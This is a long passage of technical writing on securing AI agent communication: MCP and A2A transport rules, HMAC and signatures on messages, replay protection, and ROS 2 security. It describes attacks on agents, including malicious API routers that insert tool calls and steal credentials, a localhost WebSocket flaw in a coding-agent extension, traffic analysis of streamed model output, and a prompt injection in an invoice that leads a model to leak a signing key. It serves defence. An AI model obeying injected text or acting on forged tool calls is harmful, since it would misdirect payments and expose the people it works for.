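Technical standards use "must" for a strict requirement and "should" for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, has fewer strict requirements for transport than one might expect. For tool servers reached over HTTP, Model Context Protocol lists three protections:

- The server must check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website that a request comes from.
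- A server running locally should accept connections only from its own machine.
- The server should authenticate all connections.

Encryption is not on this list. It is covered by a separate set of access rules, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. Developers who adopt them must follow the communication rules of OAuth 2.1. *Authorization* explicitly requires the login server to use HTTPS, and the address receiving the login code to use HTTPS or be on the user's own machine. These rules don't apply to an MCP server with no access control, and Zhou and colleagues found that about 40% of the live public servers had none.

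The access rules are stricter about tokens, which the client must send with every request and never in the web address. The server must check that the token was issued for that server, and it must not accept or pass on any other. Without this check, a dishonest document-scanning tool could present the token it received from the agent to the payment tool.

The July revision also removed sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a reference, which the client returns as an ordinary argument of the next tool call. The reference may therefore pass through the prompt and the model's output, where other text can influence it, so treating it as proof of who is calling would be unwise.

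*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six changes to the access rules, all based on established OAuth practice. One deals with agents that use several login servers. If the response names the server that issued a login code, the client must compare that name with the one it recorded at the start before sending the code anywhere. This stops a hostile login server from tricking the client into handing over a code that came from an honest one. The protection is partial because login servers are only advised to include their names, and the client may continue without one if the server hasn't announced that it supports this feature.

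A2A is stricter about encryption. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the protocol's first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026. According to the summary in ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol*, that version requires production systems to use HTTPS and servers to authenticate every incoming request, by API key, OAuth, mutual TLS or another declared method. The summary lists TLS 1.3 as the recommended version, while agentic-portal.pages.dev's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* and an early specification from A2A Protocol list TLS 1.2 or higher.

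In both the early specification and the summary of version 1.0, clients "should" check the server's certificate but are not required to. The whole handshake depends on this check. A client that skips it is safe from someone who only listens, but not from someone who can intercept messages and answer them.

### Intermediaries

Suppose the company puts a gateway between the harness and the payment tool to track usage. The harness opens a TLS connection to the gateway and sends an order to pay 4,800 euros into the supplier's account. The gateway decrypts the order, reads it, and sends it on to the payment tool over a second TLS connection.

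The harness and the payment tool each have a secure connection to the gateway, but not to each other. An attacker who controls the gateway can therefore change the account number in a payment order before forwarding it. Both connections still have valid certificates, and every authentication tag is correct because the gateway computes a new one for the altered order. Mutual TLS on both connections doesn't prevent this. It proves to the payment tool that the gateway is genuine, but the tool still has to trust the gateway about who sent the order and what it originally said.

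The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes some of this inspection easier by requiring clients to copy the name of the requested tool from the message body into an HTTP header, so that gateways and monitoring tools can route requests without reading the body. A server can also mark arguments for copying. The server must reject a request if the header and body disagree, which catches a gateway that changes only one of them, but a malicious gateway would change both. If the payment tool marked the account number for copying, the number would probably also appear in the logs of every gateway along the way.

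Many developers also put an intermediary in front of the model. An LLM API router offers models from several providers through a single address, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) mentions lower costs, easier key management and fallback to another model as reasons to use one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that switching to a router requires changing only the address in the client's settings, and that the router then has the whole exchange in plain text: the prompt, the response, and the input and output of every tool. The certificate check triggers no warning because the router is the server the client meant to reach.

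A router can therefore write tool calls that the model never made. In a chat, the user would at least read the altered text, but a coding agent may run it as a command on the developer's computer, and the invoice agent may send it to the bank.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how often this happens. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They also planted credentials of their own to see whether anyone would use them. The results were:

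- Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses.
- Two used triggers to avoid detection, so that they attacked only under certain conditions.
- Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted.
- One took cryptocurrency from a wallet after receiving its private key.

Nine out of 428 is about 2%. The true share of dangerous routers in this sample could well be higher, because a router that misbehaves only for a particular user or project may pass a test. The sample came from cheap resellers and free public services, so it is weak evidence about large commercial gateways or gateways that companies run for themselves.

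An honest router can also become dangerous if it relies on a stolen key or a service that someone else has set up carelessly. Liu and colleagues studied this by deliberately leaking an OpenAI key, which strangers used to generate 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They also set up decoy services with weak security, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running in an autonomous mode nicknamed YOLO, so a person would have been unlikely to check a false command.

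According to Liu and colleagues, no model provider enforces cryptographic integrity from the model to the client. Such protection would require a MAC or signature on the message itself, made with a key that the intermediary does not have. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* instead proposes running the router in protected hardware that can prove which code it is running.

Companies sometimes inspect employees' traffic through a proxy that their own developers don't know about. They install an extra certificate authority on every work computer, and the proxy uses it to issue a certificate for any site that a program tries to reach. An agent on such a computer may accept the proxy's certificate as if it were the model provider's. The agent's operator can detect the proxy by checking who issued the certificate.

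### Queues and logs

A message broker is an intermediary that may also hold messages for later delivery. If the payment tool is down for maintenance, the broker may write the harness's order to disk and deliver it an hour later. The TLS connection that brought the order has closed by then, and anyone with access to the disk can read or change the order. The broker will then deliver the changed version over a new connection with a valid tag. Brokers also often move undelivered messages to a separate queue, where they may stay until someone deletes them.

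Logs similarly weaken confidentiality. Developers commonly record an agent's full prompts and tool calls so they can later work out why it did something. The invoice agent's log therefore accumulates suppliers, account numbers and amounts. Forward secrecy doesn't protect this log, because a thief who has it doesn't need the session keys that both ends have deleted. Stored records need encryption and integrity checks separate from those of the connection.

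### Links inside one machine

Components on the same machine often communicate without TLS. For example, the local transport in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses pipes. Under MCP, servers using this transport should not use OAuth and should instead take their credentials from the environment, usually from variables that the parent program sets when it starts the server. This is reasonable because the operating system blocks outside access to the pipes, although other programs running under the same user account may be able to read the variables.

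Sockets on localhost need more care, as a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed in June 2025. Claude Code runs in a terminal, and an extension connects it to an editor such as VS Code. The extension contained an MCP server that listened on localhost for WebSocket connections, which stay open for messages in both directions, but the server didn't check who was connecting.

Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes how any website that a developer visited could exploit this. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's data, but this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, and a script on the page can open one to the visitor's own computer. The extension chose its port number dynamically, so the script tried one port after another until the server answered. The script could then list and call the available tools. The developer didn't have to click on anything,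 and the browser gave no warning.

Through these tools, an attacker could read any file on the computer and run code in Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with executable code. The attacker could also see which files were open and what the developer had selected, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. The flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, affected versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the VS Code extension and early versions of the plug-in for JetBrains editors.

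In version 1.0.24, Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a token, which the extension stores in a local file. Claude Code reads the file and presents the token when it connects. A web page can't read local files, so it can't obtain the token, but malware running under the developer's account might be able to.

Encryption would not have prevented the attack. The malicious page was a party to the connection, so TLS would have protected its commands like any other client's. The server had no way to authenticate its clients. It could also have detected the page by checking the Origin header, as MCP requires for HTTP, because browsers set that header and scripts can't change it. Programs outside the browser can set it to anything, so the check doesn't replace a token.

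Datadog Security Labs mentions a similar flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The flaw let a website run code on a developer's computer and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Some other MCP servers listen on all of the machine's network addresses instead of only localhost, so anyone on the same local network can connect to them.

A Unix domain socket is often a better choice for two local programs that don't need to communicate with a browser. It has no port that a web page could connect to, its file permissions control which users may connect, and on most systems the server can get the connecting user's identity from the operating system.

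### What encrypted traffic still reveals

TLS hides the content of messages but not their size or timing. An observer can also see which addresses an agent contacts. If the observer sees the invoice agent get a reply from its model and connect to the bank a moment later, they can infer that it has probably made a payment.

An observer can learn more from the sizes of encrypted records. Unless the sender adds padding, a record is as long as its content plus a fixed number of bytes, so an order for 48,000 euros is one byte longer than an otherwise identical order for 4,800.

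The leak is worse when a model streams its answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready, because the observer gets a long series of sizes and intervals. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this series reveals the subject of a conversation. They took the role of an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network who can record encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it.

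Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. From the recorded traffic, they kept only the size of each TLS record and the time since the previous one, and trained three types of classifier on this data to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

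Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and the three lowest, between 71% and 78%, were for Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5. In most cases, the sizes alone were enough to identify the topic.

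A government that monitors millions of people would care mainly about false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They calculated that, for the same number of models, 17, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

They rightly advise caution about this projection. For four of the models, the calculated precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among the test's roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected, would account for the whole drop. A test of that size can't establish that mass surveillance would be free of false alarms, although it can show that the traffic leaks information.

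The experiment covered only one topic, used single questions, and tested models that providers have since replaced. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to leak more, and their classifiers improved with more training data. They did not test agents. An agent's traffic may be easier to classify in one respect, because it repeats the same sequence of calls for each task.

They also measured three defences, using GPT-4o-mini, which was especially vulnerable. The table shows the classifier's score before and after.

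| Defence | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each streamed piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every message |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in larger steps |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested, but it isn't reliable. Some providers already sent several tokens at a time, and their traffic still gave away some conversations. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, and Cloudflare had done so after earlier research. McDonald and Bar Or believe this padding probably makes the present attack impractical, even though the score remains high. Padding every message to the same size and sending at a constant rate would hide far more, but would use considerably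 more bandwidth and add considerable delay.

An agent can limit what an observer learns from message size and timing more easily than a chat service can. Nobody watches the invoice agent's text appear word by word, so the harness can request the complete answer in one piece. An observer then sees only the answer's total size and the time it took. Padding a 300-byte payment order to 1,024 bytes hides the lengths of the amount and the supplier's name, and adds less than a kilobyte per payment.

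## Message authentication codes and signatures on individual messages

TLS protects a payment order only while it travels over one connection. A gateway that decrypts the order can change it, and so can anyone with access to the disk of a message queue. The sender can therefore attach a MAC or a digital signature to the order itself. This tag stays with the order through every gateway and queue, and the receiver can check it hours later. An intermediary without the key can still read, delay or discard the order, but the receiver can detect any change.

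*AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the same reason for signing messages between agents. AWS considers authenticated TLS typically sufficient when two agents communicate directly within one trust zone, a group of components that share a level of trust. It recommends adding signatures when messages cross zones, carry sensitive data or pass through intermediaries.

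### How HMAC works

The most widely used MAC is HMAC, which Mihir Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk published in 1996. It works with any standard hash function H, such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. The tag for a message m under a key K is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ XOR opad) ∥ H((K′ XOR ipad) ∥ m)),

where ∥ joins two strings end to end. K′ is the key padded with zeros to 64 bytes, the size of the blocks in which SHA-256 processes its input. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 36 and 5c in hexadecimal, each repeated 64 times, and they turn K′ into two different keys. The inner hash combines one of these keys with the message, and the outer hash combines the other key with the result.

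A single hash of the key and the message, H(K ∥ m), would be unsafe. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, updating a 32-byte internal state, and the final state is the hash. An attacker who sees the tag can load it into their own copy of SHA-256 and continue hashing. Without knowing the key, they can then compute a valid tag for the original message followed by some filler bytes and any text they choose. If the payment tool used the last account number in an order, the attacker could redirect the money by adding their own. HMAC prevents this because the outer hash conceals the final state of the inner one.

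Putting the key at the end, as in H(m ∥ K), is weak because two messages of the same length with the same hash may get the same tag. For the old hash function MD5, an attacker with an ordinary computer can find such pairs in seconds. HMAC does not depend on such pairs being hard to find. Bellare later proved HMAC secure as long as the hash function's basic building block looks random to anyone without the key. Even HMAC with MD5 has no known practical forgery, though the IETF advises against it in new designs.

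Cryptographers define the security of a MAC with a game. The attacker may request tags for as many messages of their choice as they like. They win if they then produce a valid tag for a message they have not requested a tag for. Without the key, producing such a tag is infeasible for HMAC-SHA256. A random guess at a 32-byte tag succeeds with probability 1 in 2^256.

The claim depends on the key being random. If a developer uses a password as the key, an attacker who has recorded one message and its tag can try millions of likely passwords on their own computer until one gives the same tag. A good key for HMAC-SHA256 is 32 bytes from a secure random number generator.

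### One payment order from start to finish

Suppose the harness and the payment tool share a key K, and the harness wants to pay 4,800 euros for invoice 2071. It first writes the order as a single line of text in a fixed format:

```
{"account":"40718823","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","from":"harness","invoice":"2071","nonce":"5b0e93c47fa12d6688c1e07b3a94fd52","task":"october-invoices-17","time":"2026-10-07T09:15:00Z","to":"payment-tool","type":"payment-order-v1"}
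```

The harness computes HMAC(K, m) over these bytes and sends the order with the resulting 32-byte tag. The payment tool puts the order it receives into the same format, computes a tag with its own copy of K, and compares it with the tag it received. If the tags match, the order is the one that the harness wrote.

Suppose an attacker who controls a gateway changes the account number from 40718823 to 40718828. The payment tool computes a new tag over the changed text. Although only one digit changed, about half of the new tag's 256 bits differ from the original's, so the tool rejects the order. The attacker can't compute a matching tag without K. The check digits in many bank account numbers would also catch a single wrong digit, but the attacker can calculate correct check digits for any account.

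The payment tool should take the same time to compare two tags no matter where they differ. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong byte, so an attacker who can measure the tool's response time precisely enough could guess a valid tag one byte at a time. Most programming languages have a function for comparing values in constant time.

### The same data must give the same bytes

HMAC takes bytes as input, so a program must first encode a message's fields, such as an amount and an account number, as bytes. The sender and receiver must encode the same fields as exactly the same bytes, and different fields must never produce the same bytes.

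Simply joining the fields fails the second requirement. The genuine order has invoice number 2071 and amount 4800, which join to make 20714800. An order to pay 14,800 euros for invoice 207 produces the same string, so the tag for one order is valid for the other. A dishonest supplier who can alter messages could therefore collect an extra 10,000 euros without breaking HMAC.

The simplest fix is to write each field's length in front of it. The genuine order then becomes 4:20714:4800 and the forged one 3:2075:14800. A separator such as a comma works only if it can never appear inside a field, and a supplier's name may well contain a comma.

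Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses length prefixes in AttestMCP, a scheme for authenticating MCP tool calls. Its tag is

σ = HMAC(K_session, session ∥ tool ∥ hash(arguments)),

where K_session is a key that the two sides establish when they connect, and ∥ here includes the length prefixes. The tag is valid only for one session, one tool and one set of arguments. An attacker can't move it from a harmless "look up balance" call to a "pay" call.

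In AttestMCP the arguments are JSON, which allows the same data to be written in many ways. Fields can be in any order, spaces between them are optional, and the same number can take several forms. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for signing MCP messages, gives the example of a field "a" with the value 1.0, which the JavaScript system Node.js writes as {"a":1} and Python writes as {"a": 1.0}. A Python harness and a JavaScript payment tool would compute different tags for the same order, so the tool would reject genuine orders.

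RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, defines one correct way to write each JSON object. It removes optional spaces, sorts the fields by name, and fixes the form of numbers and special characters. The payment order above follows these rules.

Canonicalisation under RFC 8785 can change large numbers, because it writes numbers as JavaScript does, and JavaScript can't store every whole number above about nine quadrillion. If account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 are JSON numbers, both come out as 9007199254740992, so otherwise identical orders to the two accounts would have the same tag. The order above therefore has its account number and amount in quotation marks, which makes them strings. Carelessly written JSON may also give the amount field twice, with different values, and some programs read the first value while others read the last. RFC 8785 does not allow repeated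 names, so a receiver should reject any message that contains them.

Identical bytes can have two meanings. Suppose an old version of the payment tool reads amounts in euros and a new version reads them in cents. An order containing only "amount":"4800" would make the old version pay 4,800 euros and the new one 48, and the tag would be valid in both cases. Under the Horton principle, developers should authenticate the meaning of a message as well as its bytes. In the payment order, the currency and the format version in "payment-order-v1" determine the meaning, and the tag covers both.

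A sender can also avoid canonicalisation by computing the tag over the exact bytes it sends. The receiver checks the tag against those bytes before it parses them. This leaves less room for error and is often the better choice when the two components communicate directly. However, if a gateway or queue reads the JSON and rewrites it with different spacing, the tag will no longer match.

### Replay

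A valid MAC does not show that a message is new, so a payment tool that checks only the MAC will pay again when it receives a replayed order. TLS stops replays within one connection, but a compromised gateway or a faulty queue can still deliver the same order twice over valid connections.

A replay can also be harmful without repeating a payment. *OWASP ASI07*, a summary of attacks on communication between agents by the security company PointGuard AI, mentions old delegation messages that restore access the sender has since lost. A manager might allow the invoice agent to pay up to 50,000 euros during a busy week and then withdraw this permission. An attacker could restore it by replaying the original message.

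To prevent this, the sender puts a few extra fields in the message, and the tag covers them along with everything else. The payment tool then makes these checks before it pays:

1. Tag: is it valid under the key of the component that the message names as its sender? Until the tool knows this, it can't rely on any of the other fields.
2. Recipient: is the message for this payment tool? Otherwise an attacker could take an order meant for a test system and send it to the real one.
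3. Timestamp: is the message less than, say, 30 seconds old?
4. Nonce: is it absent from the list of nonces the tool has already seen? If so, the tool adds it to the list. It must check and add in one indivisible step, or two copies that arrive at the same moment could both pass.
5. Task identifier: does the message belong to a task that is still open, and is this payment one that the tool has not already made for it?

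The timestamp keeps the list of nonces short. Once a message is more than 30 seconds old, the tool will reject it for its age and can delete its nonce. At 100 messages a second, the list needs 100 × 30 = 3,000 entries. With 16 bytes for each nonce and eight for its expiry time, the list takes up 72 kilobytes. An attacker without the key can't fill the list with invented nonces, because their messages fail the tag check first.

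The *MCPS Developer Guide*, the manual for software that implements Sharif's proposal, describes a five-minute window. At the same rate, this would need 30,000 entries, which is still a small number. The guide lists two checks in the software's verification function, the signature and the timestamp, so a developer should make sure that something also rejects repeated nonces.

A short window requires accurate clocks. If the harness's clock is a minute slow, the payment tool will reject all its orders. The tool must also keep its list when it restarts, or wait 30 seconds before accepting orders again. If the company runs several copies of the payment tool, the copies must share one list, because an attacker could otherwise send the same order to each copy.

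Queues are harder to handle, because an order that waits an hour while the payment tool is down for maintenance will be far too old when it arrives. The harness could give such orders an expiry time two hours ahead, and the tool would keep their nonces until then. Even if all 100 messages a second had this expiry time, the list of nonces would have 720,000 entries and take up about 17 megabytes.

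Nonces don't prevent every double payment. If a confirmation is lost and the harness sends the order again, the second message may have a new nonce and timestamp, and only the task identifier and invoice number then show that it is a repeat. The tool should keep its record of paid invoices much longer than its record of nonces, and respond to a repeated order with the original confirmation.

In the published formula for AttestMCP, the authentication tag covers the session, the tool and the arguments, but not a nonce or a timestamp. Maloyan lists replay protection with nonces and timestamps as a separate mechanism. An implementer should make sure the tag covers those values too, since an attacker could otherwise attach a new nonce to an old call.

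### MACs compared with signatures

Because the sender and receiver of a MAC share its key, any component that can verify a MAC can also forge one.

When all the components share a single key, which is the easiest arrangement to set up, a valid tag proves only that the message came from some member of the group. An attacker who takes over the perception component, which handles files from strangers, could write a payment order with "from":"harness" and give it a valid tag. AWS lists using a single shared encryption key as a common mistake, because a leak of that key affects every message.

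A separate MAC key for each pair of components limits the damage if a key is stolen. With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten components need 45 keys. With signatures, each component has one private key and the other components have the matching public key, so ten components need ten key pairs.

| | One MAC key for all | One MAC key per pair | One signing key per component |
|---|---|---|---|
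| Keys for ten components | 1 | 45 | 10 key pairs |
| Secret keys in each component | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Who could have made a valid tag | Any of the ten | Either of two | The holder of the private key |
| Messages that a thief of perception's keys can forge | All | Those to or from perception | Those from perception |
| Usual size of the tag | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |

The figure of 45 applies only if every component communicates with every other. In many agents, every message passes through the harness, so ten components need only nine MAC keys. The invoice agent needs three, one each for perception, memory and the payment tool. For an agent like this, pairwise MACs are simple and sufficient.

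Signatures are more useful than MACs when several receivers need to check the same message, or when someone may later dispute it. If the company's auditors hold only the public key, they can verify every payment order in the log but cannot forge one. A gateway can likewise check a signed order before forwarding it. To check a MAC, it would need the secret key, which would also let it forge orders. Banks sometimes get a similar result from MACs by keeping the receiver's copy of the key in a hardware module that can check tags but is restricted from generating them.

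Public keys don't have to be secret, but each component must have the correct ones. If an attacker replaces the harness's public key in the payment tool's settings with their own, the tool will accept orders signed by the attacker. The certificates described in the section on TLS solve this problem by linking each public key to a component's name.

Signatures also allow mistakes that MACs do not. ECDSA, the method in Sharif's proposal, needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same number can calculate the private key. Sharif therefore requires the signer to derive the number from the key and the message, except in hardware modules with a good random number generator. Anyone can also turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid signature for the same message. A payment tool that recognised repeated messages by their signatures would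 miss the copy, so Sharif allows only one of the two forms.

Some libraries for signed web tokens once read the verification method from the token being verified. An attacker could forge a token, label it as using a MAC, and compute the tag with the server's public key as the secret key. The server, which held this public key for checking signatures, used it to check the MAC and accepted the forgery. The receiver should therefore decide in advance which method it will accept from each sender.

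Speed is rarely a reason to choose a message authentication code over a signature, or the reverse, in an agent. An ordinary processor computes an HMAC for a short message in about a microsecond and a signature typically in tens of microseconds. Maloyan measured less than 0.1 milliseconds per call for AttestMCP, which also checks permissions, compared with 300 to 800 milliseconds for the model's answer.

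### Who should hold the keys

The harness should hold the key and compute the tag, and the key should never appear in the model's input. A model can repeat any text in its input, so an attacker could use a prompt injection in an invoice to get the model to include the key in an email or a payment description. The prompt may also pass through a router and end up in several logs. Anyone who found the key there could sign payment orders without going through the agent.

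The model doesn't need the key, because it outputs an ordinary tool call and the harness adds the nonce, timestamp and tag after checking that the agent may make this call. In AttestMCP, the key also stays in the software that sends and receives messages, outside the model's context. A compromised MCP server can send the model hostile text, but it can't forge a message from the client or another server.

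This arrangement protects the key but does not show that an order is legitimate. Maloyan points out that the tag confirms the source of a call but not the intent behind it, so a payment request caused by prompt injection also gets a valid tag.

The harness can protect the key further by using a key service, which stores private keys and signs messages on request. AWS recommends this for agents. An attacker who takes over the harness can still ask the service to sign false orders, but can't copy the key and go on using it after the company has shut them out. The service can also raise an alarm if a component that should only check signatures starts making them, or if the number of signatures suddenly rises. However, each signature requires a request to the key service, which is much slower than signing locally and fails when the service is unavailable.

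AWS suggests separate signing keys for each trust zone, which limits the damage if a key leaks. But if several agents in a zone share a key, a signature proves only which zone a message came from. For the receiver to know which agent sent it, each agent must have its own key and be allowed to sign only with that key.

The company also needs to replace keys from time to time, and immediately after a leak. If every message includes an identifier for the key its sender used, the payment tool can accept both the old and the new key for a short time while the company updates the harness.

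### What security agencies and OWASP recommend

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to sign and verify MCP messages. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) explains that MCP relies on transport encryption such as TLS but can't enforce it, and doesn't check message integrity. The NSA suggests putting signatures directly in the JSON of sensitive messages. It also recommends expiry times and replay protection, so that a request is valid only for a certain time and context.

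The NSA adds that MCP does not ensure that a repeated request has no further effect. It leaves this to the client, whose developers often implement it badly or forget it. With the invoice agent, a repeated request would then cause a second payment.

The recommendation to sign messages does not specify a signature method, canonical form or way of distributing keys, so two companies could both follow it and still be unable to verify each other's messages. A company that runs both the harness and the payment tool can choose any sound format and start using it at once, but an agent that uses tools from many suppliers needs a common standard.

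The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of security risks for AI agents in December 2025. Entry ASI07 is insecure communication between agents. In its announcement, OWASP (2025) described spoofed messages that "misdirected entire clusters" of agents and stressed that such risks are not theoretical. It named incidents for some other entries, such as memory poisoning, but none for ASI07, so the announcement is weak evidence of how often attackers forge messages in practice.

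Aikido, a security company, summarises the list's remedies for ASI07 as mutual TLS, signed messages, replay protection, and authentication when agents look for each other. In its guide to MCP servers, OWASP also asks for signatures on all tool manifests, the files that describe what a server's tools do. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a vendor's commentary, calls this aspirational because MCP has no built-in way to sign manifests.

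### Signed agent cards

A2A has a standard for signatures, but it covers descriptions of agents, not messages. Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file with its address, abilities and the kinds of authentication it accepts. Other agents read the card before contacting it. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for a framework that supports A2A, explains that someone who can alter a card can send callers to a different server or remove the requirement to authenticate.

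The agent's operator can prevent this by signing the card. The signer removes fields that have default values, puts the rest into the RFC 8785 form, and signs the result in the common JSON Web Signature format. The library *car-a2a 0.6.0* does this because JSON software in Rust and Python may put the fields in different orders.

RFC 8785 does not remove default values, so each A2A program has to do this separately. According to a bug report, one verifier instead put empty fields back into the card before checking it. This changed the bytes, so the verifier rejected genuine cards that Google's Python software had signed.

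Signing agent cards is optional in version 1.0 of A2A. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, cards "may" have signatures, and clients "should" verify them if they do. An attacker who can alter a card could therefore delete its signature without being detected, unless the client knows that the agent always signs. Operators must decide for themselves whose signatures to trust, where to get the public keys, and what to do when a key is no longer valid. In AG2, signing and checking are separate features, and developers must switch on both.

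Software for version 1.0 has arrived gradually. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists development kits for six programming languages and reports that the JavaScript kit reached its stable 1.0 release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. An agent may therefore have to work with partners whose software predates the current rules for some time.

The signature on a card also doesn't protect the messages that follow. A signed card can give the invoice agent the correct address for a partner's payment service, but the agent's orders to that service are unsigned unless the two companies add signatures.

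### Proposals at the IETF and software in use

The most detailed public proposal for signing MCP messages is MCPS, which Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI submitted to the IETF in March 2026. It gives each message an "mcps" field that contains a signature, a nonce and a timestamp. Each agent has a "passport", a signed file that links its public key to its identity and web address. Companies can issue passports themselves without relying on a central service.

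MCPS has five trust levels. At level 0, the receiver verifies nothing. Level 1 requires signed messages and a passport from any issuer, and level 2 requires an issuer that the receiver already trusts. At level 3, servers must also sign the descriptions of their tools, so that a client can detect a changed description. Level 4 adds authentication in both directions and an immediate check that the passport has not been revoked.

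Software that doesn't support MCPS ignores the extra field, which allows gradual adoption but means that a signature has no effect on a server without MCPS support. If the server does support MCPS, an attacker could still remove the field and pass the message off as unsigned, so the server has to refuse any message below its required security level. MCPS also makes the two sides sign a record of how they agreed on their security settings, which lets them detect an attacker who tried to get them to agree on a weaker level.

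Sharif notes that a signature on a tool's description shows who wrote it, but a malicious author can still sign a harmful description. Sharif also notes that MCPS does not encrypt messages or replace OAuth.

MCPS is described in an Internet-Draft and is not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Sharif submitted the first version without the backing of an IETF working group, and it expired on 14 September 2026. A copy of the IETF's collection also contains a version numbered 01. The reference software has a Business Source License, which typically restricts commercial use, and CyberSecAI's *MCPS* page mentions a pending patent. The license and the patent could both discourage other companies from adopting MCPS.

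Other drafts cover related problems. Sharif's IETF draft *ATTP* puts signatures, nonces and timestamps in the headers of HTTP requests from agents to web services. The IETF draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes signed records of decisions about tool calls, which an auditor can check without contacting the issuer. Nandakumar and Jennings's *SD Agent* (2026) proposed a way for an A2A agent to reveal only some of the signed facts about itself, but they have since replaced that draft.

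Developers can already use Microsoft software that puts an HMAC-SHA256 tag on every MCP tool call and response, without waiting for these drafts to become standards. The software requires keys of at least 32 bytes and rejects reused nonces. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* also includes HMAC tags in its specification for a gateway that inspects all tool calls. A gateway that makes or checks the tags must have the secret key, so the tags can't protect the agent from a compromised gateway.

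It is unclear how many agents use message tags. The two surveys of MCP servers described earlier did not measure their use. Yan, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that only 720 of 9,403 servers contained any cryptographic code, so at most about 8% of them could have been checking tags on the messages they received, unless a gateway or an outside library did the checking.

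## Perception: protecting sensor data and other input

Robots and cars had separate perception and control components on a shared network long before anyone built agents from language models. A laser scanner publishes its measurements, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the wheels. An attacker who can publish false messages on that network can stop the machine by reporting an obstacle that isn't there, or make it crash by reporting that a blocked path is clear.

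### ROS 2 and DDS Security

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a popular framework for robot software. A ROS robot runs many small programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. A camera node might publish images on one topic, and every node subscribed to it receives them. According to *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018), security was not a focus of ROS, which began as a way for academics and hobbyists to share code. The first version did not authenticate messages, so any program that could reach the network could publish false sensor readings.

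Its successor, ROS 2, leaves communication to separate software called middleware. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*, describe the default, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), as a standard first developed for fields such as aerospace and defence. DDS has no central broker, and nodes find each other and communicate directly. Its security extension, DDS Security, has five parts, of which ROS 2 uses three, according to Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*:

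- Authentication: each process has a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls.
- Access control: each process also has a signed permissions file, which lists the topics it may publish or read.
- Cryptography: AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, protects the messages.

Two processes begin with a handshake much like the one in mutual TLS. TLS has no equivalent of the permissions file, which lets the controller refuse motor commands from the camera even if an attacker has stolen the camera's key. The attacker can still publish false images.

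These protections are off by default. An owner who switches them on gets "permissive" mode unless they also ask for strict mode. In permissive mode, a process that can't find its key files starts without protection. Protected processes don't communicate with it, so a mistyped folder name may cut off a single sensor. But if the same mistake affects every process, the whole robot runs unprotected and appears to work normally. In strict mode, a process without its key files doesn't start.

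*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, reports that teams often don't use DDS Security because of the work involved in configuring it and managing certificates. Owners who choose Zenoh, an alternative middleware, which ROS 2 has fully supported since 2025, must set up Zenoh's own protections instead.

### What the protection costs

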